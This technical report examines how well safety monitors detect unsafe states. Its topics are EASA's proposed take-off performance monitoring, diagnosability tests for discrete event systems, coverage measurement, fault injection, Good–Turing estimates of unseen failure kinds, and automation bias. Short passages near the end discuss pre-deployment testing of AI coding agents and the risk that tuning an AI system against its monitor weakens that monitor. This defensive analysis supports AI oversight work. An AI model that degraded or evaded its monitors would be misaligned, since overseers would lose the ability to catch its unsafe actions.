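| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| First three checks on all large aeroplanes | +6 | +4 |
| Parameter and position checks on all, acceleration monitor on large transport aircraft only | +7 | +5 |
| First three checks, on large transport aircraft only | Not considered | +4 |

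"Large transport aircraft" here means those of at least 35 tonnes that carry cargo or more than 19 passengers. EASA chose the third option for both groups because it had the same safety score as requiring everything everywhere and cost less. Development and certification are estimated to cost about €103 million over ten years.

EASA exempted smaller aircraft from the acceleration monitor because none of the listed occurrences involving them needed it. The list contains only four such occurrences, all position errors: a business jet at Brisbane, another at Sofia, a turboprop at Canberra and the regional jet at Lexington. Even if half of all serious take-off errors on smaller aircraft were detectable only by measuring acceleration, a random sample of four would contain none of them about 6% of the time ((1/2)⁴ = 1/16). The list is therefore weak support for the exemption. The design of the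 aircraft is better support, because some of them do not let pilots reduce take-off thrust, which removes one source of error.

EASA also left out weight and balance systems, although they were the only check that could have detected eight of the occurrences. Engineers have tried to build them since the 1940s, but airlines often removed or disabled early versions because they were inaccurate and hard to calibrate. EASA notes that the eight occurrences mostly ended in tail strikes or abandoned take-offs without injury, though its list records minor injuries in three of them.

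EASA's *Proposed amendment to CS-25* (2025) requires an alert for conditions that make take-off unsafe given the aircraft's actual weight. But before the take-off roll, the minimum check in the guidance only looks for weights that are out of range or inconsistent. If the crew entered the same plausible but wrong weight everywhere, it would pass. The acceleration monitor might catch the error later on large transport aircraft, but nothing in the minimum list would catch it on smaller ones.

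The draft allows the monitor to fail without indication up to once in 1,000 flight hours. By the formula for undetected failures, a monitor that failed at that rate and was tested every 10 hours would be out of action about 0.5% of the time. EASA considers this acceptable because a silent failure reduces the safety margin without changing how the aircraft flies. After the Madrid crash, Spain's investigators criticized a similar classification of the older take-off warning.

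### Objections and the unfinished standard

In workshops before the proposal, Airbus, Boeing and Embraer supported its aims but opposed fitting the monitors to aircraft already in service. EASA reports that they cited technical obstacles and prohibitive costs for old designs. De Havilland argued that the data did not justify a requirement for its DHC-8 turboprop, and ATR warned that its avionics might need more memory and processing capacity. EASA expects 92% of the fleet to have the monitors 25 years after the rules take effect.

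The technical standard comes from a joint working group of RTCA and EUROCAE, which write aviation electronics standards in the United States and Europe respectively. EUROCAE and RTCA's *"Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy" Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that in April 2025, Airbus doubted that current technology could meet EASA's intended guidance. An on-board system uses its own performance model, which gives different results from the certified flight manual. Airbus feared the system would raise nuisance alerts if EASA expected the two to match. Unpredicted wind could also cause nuisance alerts. The group's chair from Gulfstream added that some runways lack the necessary data.

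Another dispute was over whether the monitor should allow for the loss of an engine, as take-off planning does. Boeing argued that a monitor cannot predict the remaining distance in real time while assuming an engine failure. EASA accepted that this might be too difficult and said that comparing performance with the available runway during the roll would be enough. But the published draft says that the reference distance should account for an engine failure at V1, the decision speed.

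The members also disagreed about when an alert is useful. Boeing's representative wanted none if the take-off was still safe, for example if the weight was badly wrong but the runway was very long. A representative of the pilots' union ALPA wanted one whenever performance was far from the plan, and the Gulfstream chair wanted one if a tail strike was likely. These views reflect different definitions of a safe outcome, so auditors have to settle the definition before they list any conditions.

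By January 2026, RTCA and EUROCAE were working on a coverage map, a table that matches each type of check with one of three stages: looking for gross errors, validating the plan at the start of the take-off, and monitoring the roll (*Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy*, 2026). They recognized that checks for gross errors might not cover every kind of mistake. They also noted that many aircraft have no sensor for weight and balance, so the standard could require a weight and balance check only on aircraft that have one.

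The discussion revealed a gap in an arming condition. An acceleration alert that arms only at a certain speed may never arm if the aircraft accelerates very slowly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's representative compared this with an incident at Kuusamo, Finland, in December 2021, when a Boeing 737's co-pilot did not press the button that sets take-off thrust. Neither pilot noticed the low thrust until the aircraft was airborne. The group did not agree on whether the standard should require an alert for very low acceleration.

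The timetable is also unsettled. EASA planned to issue the rule for new designs in mid-2026, but as of January 2026 it had not responded to comments on the proposal. The working group has asked RTCA to publish the standard in June 2027, later than the March target on EUROCAE's *Take-off Performance Awareness and Alerting System (TOPAAS)* page. The rule may therefore come out before the standard manufacturers would use to comply with it. The UK regulator has not decided whether to require the monitors.

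### Conditions that never reach the list

A list of conditions contains what analysts imagined or investigators recorded. EASA's list has codes for dragging brakes, deflated tyres, uneven thrust, wind, and damage or contamination that worsens the aircraft's aerodynamics. It records no occurrences under any of these codes because EASA was looking for cases with wrong figures or wrong positions. Dragging brakes do happen, and Airbus told the working group about a case in which its own system had raised an alert.

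The choice of cases also affects the percentages. EASA included a 2004 crash at Baku, in which the crew of an Ilyushin 76 apparently forgot to extend the flaps and three people died. It did not include the 2008 Spanair crash at Madrid, where the crew made the same mistake and 154 people died. Existing rules require a warning for retracted flaps, which could justify leaving out Madrid, but the same reasoning would exclude Baku, where the aircraft did not comply with those rules. If the list included both crashes, the errors that the three proposed checks could detect would account for 64% of the deaths instead of 99%.

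Events without serious consequences often go unrecorded. RTCA and EUROCAE list alert rates that Airbus supplied for its checks on the A320 fleet. Per million take-offs, there were 5,000 alerts for take-off speeds that disagreed, 700 for speeds that nobody had entered, 300 for an aircraft that was not on the planned runway, 80 for one on a taxiway and 10 for a runway that was too short. Some were probably false alarms, but the figures do not show how many. Even so, EASA's list has only ten attempted or completed take-offs from taxiways in 26 years of worldwide flying, so investigators probably see a small and unrepresentative share of the errors. Statistical methods can give some idea of how much a list omits, but they cannot identify the missing conditions.

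Some conditions remain unmonitored even after they are listed. EASA's four checks could not have detected five of the 118 errors. In three of those five, the crew had overlooked a notice that construction had shortened the runway. At Paris in August 2008, a Boeing 737 with 192 people on board hit temporary lights and markers before climbing over a blast fence. The position checks available today use a stored database of runways, which does not include temporary closures. EASA's draft guidance names overlooked notices among the errors to prevent, but its minimum list of checks does not require the monitor to receive those notices.

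## Testing from a model whether the signals are sufficient

An auditor looking for an unsafe state that leaves a signal unchanged may fail to think of one. If engineers can describe the system as a finite set of states and the events that move it between them, a program can search every possibility. Control engineers call this kind of description a discrete event system.

Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace the method to work in 1992 and 1993 on car exhaust systems at Ford and on heating and ventilation systems at the University of Michigan. Both kinds of system had few sensors, so engineers had to infer faults such as a stuck valve from limited data. The Michigan group first analysed a heating circuit with a controller, valve, pump, boiler, fan and coil. It had only two sensors, one for flow and one for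 pump pressure.

### When a fault is diagnosable

Some events in such a model are observable, like a command or a sensor reading. Others, usually including the faults, are unobservable. A run is a sequence of events that the model allows. For a run *w*, let *P*(*w*) be the record that remains after deleting the unobservable events.

In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues at Michigan defined a fault as diagnosable if there is a number *n* for which the following holds:

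If a run *s* ends with the fault and *t* continues it for at least *n* events, then every run *w* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) also contains the fault.

Within *n* events after the fault, the record must be one that no fault-free run could produce. This extends the earlier argument about states with the same reading to whole histories of readings.

The condition is demanding because it covers every continuation. *Overview of fault diagnosis methods for Discrete Event Systems* (Zaytoon and Lafortune, 2013) gives a six-state example in which the healthy system alternates between events *a* and *b*. After the fault, *a* can happen twice in a row, which would reveal the fault, but the system can also keep alternating forever, so the fault is not diagnosable.

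A weaker property, A-diagnosability, requires only that after a fault, some continuation that would reveal it always remains possible. The six-state example has this property. If each round has the same nonzero chance of a double *a*, the fault will eventually be revealed with probability one, but there is no limit on how long that could take.

### Two copies of the model

Sampath's group tested for diagnosability by building a diagnoser, a machine that tracks every state the system could be in given the record so far. Each state of the diagnoser is a set of the model's states, so a model with 20 states can need a diagnoser with up to about a million. *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2001) avoids this by comparing the model with itself. Lafortune and colleagues recount that Yoo and Lafortune independently found a similar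 method.

A fault is not diagnosable if a run with the fault and a run without it can produce the same record, however long they continue. The test looks for such a pair of runs.

1. Make two copies of the model and remove the fault from the second.
2. Start both copies in the initial state.
3. Let either copy take an unobservable step by itself, but require both to take every observable step together.
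4. Mark each pair of states that the copies can reach after the fault has happened in the first copy.
5. Look for a cycle of marked pairs.

If there is a cycle, the copies can go round it forever without their records differing. If there is none, they can visit each marked pair only once, so their records must differ after a limited number of steps. The method assumes that the system never stops and never goes round a loop of unobservable events.

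In a model with *n* states, the first copy can be in any of *n* states, with or without the fault, and the second can be in any of *n* states, so there are at most 2*n*² pairs. A model with 1,000 states gives at most two million pairs, few enough for an ordinary computer. The running time also depends on the number of connections between pairs. Each pair might lead to any other, so there can be about *n*⁴ connections. Jiang and colleagues give the running time of their method as fourth order in the number of states, so doubling the states can multiply the work by 16.

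Small choices in building the pairs affect how much computation the test takes. *Interval Predictability in Discrete Event Systems* (2015) describes a family of models for which the pairs and connections can be counted exactly. A model in this family with 202 states produces 20,002 pairs and 40,000 connections. Removing the unobservable steps before pairing the copies reduces the number of pairs by one but raises the number of connections to about 100 million.

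### A valve worked by hand

Suppose a controller commands a valve on a hot-water pipe to close. The valve then either closes or sticks open, and neither event is directly observable. A clock ticks once a minute. In the first design, the record contains only the command and the ticks. In the second, a sensor also reads the pipe's temperature downstream of the valve at each tick. For now, assume that the pipe cools as soon as the valve closes.

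| Step | Copy with the fault | Copy without it | Command and clock only | With temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close command | Close command | Same record | Same record |
| 2 | Valve sticks | Valve closes | Same record | Same record |
| 3 | Tick, pipe hot | Tick, pipe cold | Same record | Records differ |
| 4 | Tick, pipe hot | Tick, pipe cold | Same record, and the same pair of states as before | The copies have already parted |

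In the first design, each tick leaves the copies in the pair "stuck, closed". This is a cycle of one marked pair, so the fault is not diagnosable. No program that reads only the command and the clock can detect it. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. When the temperature reading is added, the first copy can produce only "hot" and the second only "cold". The first reading therefore distinguishes them, because they share no observable step.

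A real pipe takes time to cool, so suppose it still reads "hot" for three minutes after the valve closes. The copies now agree on three readings and differ on the fourth, so the fault is still diagnosable but takes longer to detect. If the engineers cannot put a limit on the cooling time, the model must allow a closed valve to give "hot" readings indefinitely. The cycle then returns and the fault is no longer diagnosable.

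The assumption that the system never stops also matters. Suppose a stuck valve freezes the controller, so no more events occur. The 1995 definition sets requirements only for long continuations of a faulty run. This run has none, so the fault meets the definition even though nothing has revealed it.

A common repair is to add an unobservable loop wherever the model stops. Zhang (2026) points out in *A remark on diagnosability verification* that this sometimes changes whether a system is diagnosable, although *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) states that it does not. In the frozen controller, the loop lets the model continue forever with no new readings, so the fault no longer meets the definition of diagnosable. This result is more useful for a safety check because the operator has no evidence of the fault.

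### Detection before the action

Diagnosability doesn't require a fault to be detected before it causes harm. Suppose a fitter unbolts the hot-water pipe two minutes after the close command. If the valve is stuck open, hot water sprays out, and the temperature sensor doesn't reveal the fault until its fourth reading, two minutes later. The system still passes the diagnosability test, because the test only requires detection within a finite number of readings.

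Even when every fault is eventually detectable, there may be no limit on how long detection takes. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes a small system in which every faulty run eventually becomes detectable but may look normal for any number of steps first. No fixed waiting time would make a check of that system safe.

*Safe diagnosability of discrete event systems* (2003) introduced a stricter requirement, which Paoli and Lafortune developed in a 2005 paper. The analyst lists sequences of events that must not happen after the fault. A system is safely diagnosable if the fault is diagnosable and the record always reveals it before any of these sequences happens.

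The two copies can test this as well. The program looks for a marked pair from which the faulty copy can take the forbidden action next. The system fails the test if there is even one such pair, with or without a cycle. In the pipe example, the pair after the second reading is still marked, and the fitter's next step is to unbolt the pipe.

Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, work through a similar case that passes the test. A pump moves fluid from a tank through a valve that may stick closed, and running the pump against a closed valve is unsafe. In normal operation the controller opens the valve, starts the pump, stops it and closes the valve. A sensor reports high pressure in the pipe whenever the valve is closed.

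If the valve sticks, the pressure stays high after the command to open it. No fault-free run gives that reading, so the fault is certain before the pump starts. If pressure built up in the pipe only while the pump was running, the first abnormal reading would come when the pump started, so the fault would still be diagnosable, but too late for safety.

The result also depends on how the valve can fail. In this model it can stick closed but cannot fall shut after opening normally. If it could fall shut, the last pressure reading before the start would be correct when taken but out of date, and the system would fail the test.

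Early detection is useful only if the controller can still prevent the harm. Paoli and colleagues therefore add safe controllability, which requires that the controller can always block some event between detection and the forbidden sequence. In their example, the controller can withhold the command to start the pump, then switch to a second set of rules that uses a spare valve.

When the fault itself does the damage, as when a vessel bursts, detecting it afterwards is no help, so the requirement is predictability. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) describes this as an alarm before every fault, raised only when a fault has become inevitable within a limited number of steps. This is a high standard for a pre-action check, because random faults can't be predicted this way. For those, the check can detect only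 the conditions that lead to them.

### Choosing the cheapest sensor

When a design fails the test, engineers can add a candidate sensor to the model and run the test again. The table shows this for the hot-water pipe with two possible faults, a valve that sticks open and a valve whose worn seat leaks even when its stem is fully down. The prices are invented, and each detection time is for a sensor working alone.

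| Candidate sensor | Price | Stuck valve detected | Leaking seat detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second light on the command | €20 | Never | Never |
| Downstream temperature | €200 | Fourth reading | Fourth reading |
| Switch on the valve stem | €400 | First reading | Never |
| Downstream flow meter | €1,500 | First reading | First reading |

If the fitter starts work after two readings and only a stuck valve matters, the stem switch is the cheapest choice. If a leak matters too, only the flow meter covers both faults. But if the fitter waits for the fourth reading, the temperature sensor covers both for €200. Waiting longer can thus replace an expensive sensor. Zaytoon and Lafortune describe a general form of this approach, active diagnosis, which restricts what the system may do so that its faults remain diagnosable.

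Testing every combination becomes impractical when there are many candidate sensors. Four sensors have 16 combinations, but 20 have about a million. Adding a sensor can never make two different records look the same, so if a set of sensors fails the test, every smaller set within it fails too, and the program can skip those.

Another approach starts with all the sensors and tries removing them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal makes the test fail. *The Minimal Cost Algorithm for Off-Line Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems* uses this as a first stage, with at most one test per candidate. The remaining set has no unnecessary sensor but may not be the cheapest. Suppose the fitter waits for the fourth reading and the program tries removing the sensors in the order of the table. It discards the light, the temperature sensor and the switch, and keeps the €1,500 flow meter. In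 the opposite order, it would keep the €200 temperature sensor instead. The algorithm therefore follows the removal stage with a search that takes prices into account.

The cheapest set has no spare sensors, so if any one fails, the remaining signals may be insufficient. Engineers can test for this by deleting each sensor from the model in turn. Zaytoon and Lafortune describe a more robust design that runs several diagnosers in parallel, each able to work with a different set of sensors. At least one should still diagnose correctly after any sensor failure the designers allowed for.

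### Faults missing from the model

A passing result applies only to faults in the model. If nobody had included the leaking seat, the €400 stem switch would have passed. Zaytoon and Lafortune call a complete and correct model of faulty behaviour unrealistic for complex real systems. The method therefore depends on the hazard analysis for its list of faults, but it removes much of the guesswork about whether the signals can reveal each one.

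An alternative is to model only normal behaviour and raise an alarm at anything else. Such a monitor can detect faults that nobody listed. However, Zaytoon and Lafortune report that one practical version for factories can produce many false alarms and is not guaranteed to detect any particular fault. If the model is learned from recordings, the monitor will also flag unusual but safe events that the recordings did not include.

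### Models of real plants

The number of states grows quickly when a model combines many parts. A valve with four states is easy to analyse, but 20 independent valves of this kind have 4²⁰ combined states, or about a trillion, and the test works with pairs of these. The test can therefore be impractical for large systems, even though the computation it needs is polynomial in the number of states.

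*Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) shows how hard it is to check A-diagnosability, the weaker property described above. For a single model, the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model, and for a model given as separate modules, it is among the hardest solvable with memory that grows exponentially. These are worst cases, and many real plants have structure that makes the problem easier. Engineers can also analyse one subsystem at a time or merge states whose differences do not matter, but they then have to show that the simplification has not hidden a fault.

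The test takes more computation when the signals are divided among several monitors. If each monitor receives only some of the readings and at least one must detect the fault, the test needs one faulty copy of the model and a separate fault-free copy for each monitor, because the fault-free run that produces the same readings as the faulty one may differ between monitors. For a model with *n* states and *k* monitors, there are on the order of *n*^(*k*+1) combinations of states. With 1,000 states, that is about a billion combinations for two monitors and 10¹⁸ for five. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* gives a polynomial algorithm for the version in which the fault must be detected before a safety violation. Zhang, however, argues that no polynomial algorithm is likely to exist for the basic problem with several monitors. The two claims are compatible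 if the first holds the number of monitors fixed, because the number of combinations is polynomial in *n* for any fixed *k* but exponential in *k*.

### Unreliable sensors and learned perception

The valve example assumes that the temperature sensor is always right. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends the definition to sensors that can give different readings for the same event. The extended definition still requires every run that could have produced the record to contain the fault.

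This test can be too strict. Suppose the temperature sensor gives the wrong reading one time in ten. Both a stuck and a closed valve can then produce any sequence of "hot" and "cold", so the two copies can always produce the same readings and the fault is not diagnosable. But if the errors are independent, the chance that a stuck valve gives five "cold" readings in a row is only 1 in 100,000. Zaytoon and Lafortune describe probabilistic methods that calculate the chance that a fault has occurred instead of requiring certainty. An engineer can then choose how much doubt to accept before the action.

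Engineers can treat a neural network that interprets camera images as an unreliable sensor of this kind, but they have to specify which outputs it may give in each state. If they leave out an error that the network makes in practice, the test may pass a system whose signals are insufficient. If they allow any output in any state, the copies can always produce the same outputs, and every design that relies on the network alone fails the test. Assigning probabilities to the outputs makes this choice less stark, but only if someone can estimate them, including how often errors repeat. A network that misses a half-hidden pedestrian in one frame may well miss the same person in the next, so five clear frames can be much weaker evidence than five independent temperature readings.

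## Measuring coverage and what an alarm's silence is worth

Hazard analysis and formal models can show which unsafe states a monitor can detect. To find out how often it detects them in practice, engineers have to measure its coverage, which here means the probability that it detects an unsafe state in time, given that the state has arisen.

Coverage depends on the deadline, because "in time" is part of its definition. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993), Arlat, Costes and colleagues express coverage as a function *C*(*t*), the probability that a fault is detected within time *t*. The function rises with *t* but usually levels off below 1, because some faults are never detected. If a monitor eventually detects 99% of faults but only 80% within two seconds, its coverage is 80% for an operator who needs the alarm that quickly.

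### When 99% diagnostic coverage leaves most of the danger

Manufacturers of safety equipment often quote a different figure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines diagnostic coverage by how well automatic tests detect dangerous hardware failures. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, gives it as a ratio:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

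Suppose a chemical plant fills a vessel from road tankers, and a monitor closes the inlet valve if the level gets too high. The monitor's hardware fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. Its self-tests detect 99% of these failures, and the plant then stops filling until someone repairs the monitor. The other 1% occur once in a million hours, and technicians look for them with a full test every 10,000 hours. By the λ*T*/2 formula, the monitor has an undetected dangerous failure 0.5% of the time.

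Now suppose a tanker sometimes delivers the wrong chemical, which reacts with what is already in the vessel. Nobody put this on the list of conditions, so the monitor has no signal for it.

| Unsafe condition | Times per million deliveries | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level too high | 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong chemical | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The diagnostic coverage is 99%, but the monitor detects only a third of the unsafe deliveries. If every miss ends in an accident, the wrong chemical causes 200 of the 200.5 accidents. Raising diagnostic coverage to 99.9% with better self-tests would prevent less than half an accident in a million deliveries. The numbers are invented, but diagnostic coverage would behave the same way with real ones because it counts only failures of the monitor's own hardware.

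### Creating unsafe states on purpose

Unsafe states are usually too rare to wait for, so engineers use fault injection: they create these states and record how the monitor responds. The canary contracts used to test software monitors are a simple form of fault injection.

Arlat and colleagues describe a series of such experiments by four sets: the faults to inject, the work the system is doing at the time, the readings to record, and the measures to calculate from them. What the system is doing matters because a fault may have no effect until the system uses the faulty part. If the monitor has not responded when an experiment ends, the experiment counts as a miss, even though an alarm might have come later, so these experiments tend to underestimate eventual coverage.

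Suppose engineers inject 300 unsafe states and the monitor catches them all. If it misses each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the monitor missed more than 1% of such states, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score on the 300 tests, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on its miss rate. For *n* tests without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

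Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

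The bound applies only to the mixture of states that the engineers injected. Suppose 290 of the 300 were retracted flaps and 10 were wrong weights. Catching all 10 wrong weights still allows a miss rate of up to 26% for that condition. If half of all unsafe take-offs involve a wrong weight, the overall miss rate could be 13%, even though the alarm caught all 300 injected states. The experiment gives no bound for conditions the engineers never injected.

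Arlat and colleagues therefore recommend drawing both the faults and the workload from what the system will meet in operation. Another approach is to test each kind of fault separately and weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) discuss the statistics for this in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*. Both approaches need frequencies, which are often guesses for rare errors.

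Coverage percentages from different programs may not be comparable, as Schirmeier (2015) argues for tests that inject errors into a computer's memory. Suppose a program uses 1,000 memory cells, and an error in any of 50 of them makes it fail. It survives 95% of errors injected at random. Adding 1,000 cells that the program never uses raises the figure to 97.5%, although errors in the same 50 cells still make it fail.

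If nobody knows the frequencies, testers can at least count kinds of situation. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, did this for a simulated robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. They used STPA to find the conditions that matter, such as whether the arm is moving and whether something is in its way, and measured how many combinations of these conditions the tests included. Two yes-or-no conditions have four combinations, but 20 have about a million, so testers can usually cover only the combinations within each pair or triple of conditions. Using these measures to steer the tests worked no better than choosing tests at random, but it helped them narrow down where the safety gaps were. They caution that seeing no hazard in the tests does not guarantee safety.

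### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Nobody can inject a condition that nobody has thought of. It is still possible to estimate how often such conditions will turn up, with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is:

probability that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of incidents

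Suppose a plant has recorded 100 incidents of 20 kinds, 8 of which have happened only once. The estimate is 8/100, so about 8% of future incidents should be of kinds not in the records.

This works because an incident removed at random from the list can stand in for the next one to happen. Its kind is new only if none of the other 99 incidents share it. That is true of eight of the 100 incidents, so the next incident has an 8% chance of being a new kind. Strictly, this is an estimate for a list of 99 incidents, but the difference is small.

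The random error is larger. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n* for *n* incidents. The typical error is therefore up to 8 percentage points with 100 incidents, which is as large as the estimate, and up to 0.8 points with 10,000.

The estimate covers all the unseen kinds together. For a particular kind that is on the list but has never occurred, the rule of three applies, so if none of 100 incidents was of that kind, its share is probably below 3%. For bounds that hold for *k* such kinds at once, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a simple formula, −ln(0.05/*k*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of incidents. With 20 kinds and 100 incidents, the bound on each rises to 6%.

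The Good–Turing estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that future ones will come from the same source as those on record. It can mislead when these assumptions fail, as it does for EASA's list of take-off errors. None of the list's five classes contains exactly one occurrence, so the estimated probability that the next incident belongs to a new class is 0 out of 118. But EASA's method of choosing cases excluded dragging brakes, however common they are.

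The estimate also depends on how finely an analyst divides the occurrences into kinds. If each of the 118 occurrences counted as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. The division therefore has to suit the decision. For a monitor, it is sensible to count two occurrences as the same kind if the same check would catch both.

Software testers face the same problem when they run a program on millions of generated inputs and want to know how likely the next input is to reveal something new. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) took methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find and tested them on six open-source programs. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on, even though the testing tool chose new inputs based on what earlier ones had revealed, so its samples were not independent. But the tool's inputs are not the inputs users provide,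 so a low chance of finding something new in testing does not establish a low chance of failure in use.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of developers looking at results as they go and stopping when the estimate is low enough. This makes them likely to stop after a lucky run, which an ordinary 95% bound does not allow for.

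Their method works like a bet. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 5%, the developer starts with a stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.05 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.05 after each session with one. If the true chance is 5% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the stake after every session and stop when it reaches 20, which takes 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The rule of three would require 60, so in this example being able to check at any time takes two more sessions. The full method combines many such bets, with different stakes and starting times, so an early run of failures does not ruin the test.

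On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard Good–Turing bound. Its basic form assumes that test tasks are independent draws from the tasks the system will meet after release, although an extension allows for a known difference between the two. The method also relies on testers to recognize each failure, because a kind of failure they do not notice is never counted.

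### The probability of danger after silence

Engineers can use an estimate of coverage to work out how much a silent monitor should reassure them. Suppose one action in 1,000 starts in an unsafe state, and the monitor detects 90% of unsafe states and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe ones.

In a million actions, 1,000 are unsafe and 999,000 are safe. The monitor stays silent in 100 of the unsafe cases and in 989,010 of the safe ones. After silence, the probability of an unsafe state is therefore 100 out of 989,110, or about 1 in 9,900. In general, with prior probability π, coverage *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, it is:

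π(1 − *c*) / [π(1 − *c*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage and adds the probability of danger after an alarm.

| Coverage | Unsafe after silence | Unsafe after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 98,900 | 1 in 11 |
| 90% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 101 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the monitor sounds equally often in safe and unsafe states, so neither an alarm nor silence changes the odds. With 10% coverage, silence reduces the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100, so an operator who treats that silence as clearance takes almost the same risk as with no monitor.

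An alarm's silence also reduces the probability of some dangers much more than others. In the example of the flap-only monitor from the start of this report, 10 take-offs in a million had retracted flaps and 100 had a wrong weight. When the monitor stays silent, the chance of retracted flaps falls to nearly zero, but the chance of a wrong weight remains 100 in a million because the monitor doesn't check weight.

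A second monitor helps only if it catches unsafe states that the first one misses. If two monitors each have 90% coverage and their misses are independent, the risk of an unsafe state when neither raises an alarm falls to about 1 in 98,000. If both miss the same 10% of unsafe states, the risk stays at about 1 in 9,900.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using the 95% upper bound on the miss rate in these formulas, instead of a best estimate, can lead to poor decisions, even though it may seem cautious. Suppose one monitor has missed nothing in 100 tests and another has missed 20 unsafe states in 1,000. The upper bound is about 3% for both, so a buyer who compares bounds would see no difference. But the second monitor very probably misses about 2%, while the first may miss almost nothing. The paper recommends using all the available information and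 carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

### Retraining the driver changes the monitor's coverage

Coverage depends on which errors the monitored system makes as well as on the monitor, but these calculations treat it as a property of the monitor alone. Terrosi and colleagues' car simulations show how much the system's errors can affect coverage.

They saved five versions of the neural network that drove the car, at successive stages of training. Each version drove the same 2,400 test scenarios, made from 150 trips at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each trip at each level. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The laser-based monitor did not change. The table compares the second and fifth versions, the two safest without the monitor.

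| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, further training cut crashes by 42% when the network drove without its monitor, but crashes rose slightly when it drove with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, crashes fell by 26% without the monitor and rose by 18% with it.

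An engineer who measured coverage with the second version and reused that measurement for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The monitor still reduced crashes for every version, and the fifth version with the monitor was safer than the first. The researchers trained only one series of networks, so the experiment doesn't show how often retraining has this effect. The simulation also left out crashes caused by the monitor, such as when a car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it.

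A change to the vehicle can have a similar effect. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) studies a safety shield, a program that overrides a learned controller when its next action would be unsafe. The shield calculates braking distances from the vehicle's mass and brakes. When the researchers changed these without updating the shield, collisions occurred, mostly with weak brakes and heavy vehicles. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

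*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses less concern about a related risk, that developers could weaken a monitor by repeatedly adjusting an AI system while using that monitor to judge the results. It accepts that this could happen in principle, but expects the effect to be minor in practice and smaller than the benefits. It also recommends that monitors use different techniques from those used in training, because they need to catch what training failed to remove. The simulated car met that recommendation, with a separate sensor and a monitor that used no machine learning, but the monitor's coverage still fell. One primitive simulation does not show that the expectation is wrong for other systems, but it is a good reason to measure coverage again after each round of training.

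### People who rely on the alarm

Human operators change their behaviour too when they have a monitor. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with a simple flight simulation. The numbers below come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, which appears to describe the same experiment.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong or miss events.

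The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%, although both groups had the same gauges. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed these instructions 65% of the time, and almost a quarter followed all six.

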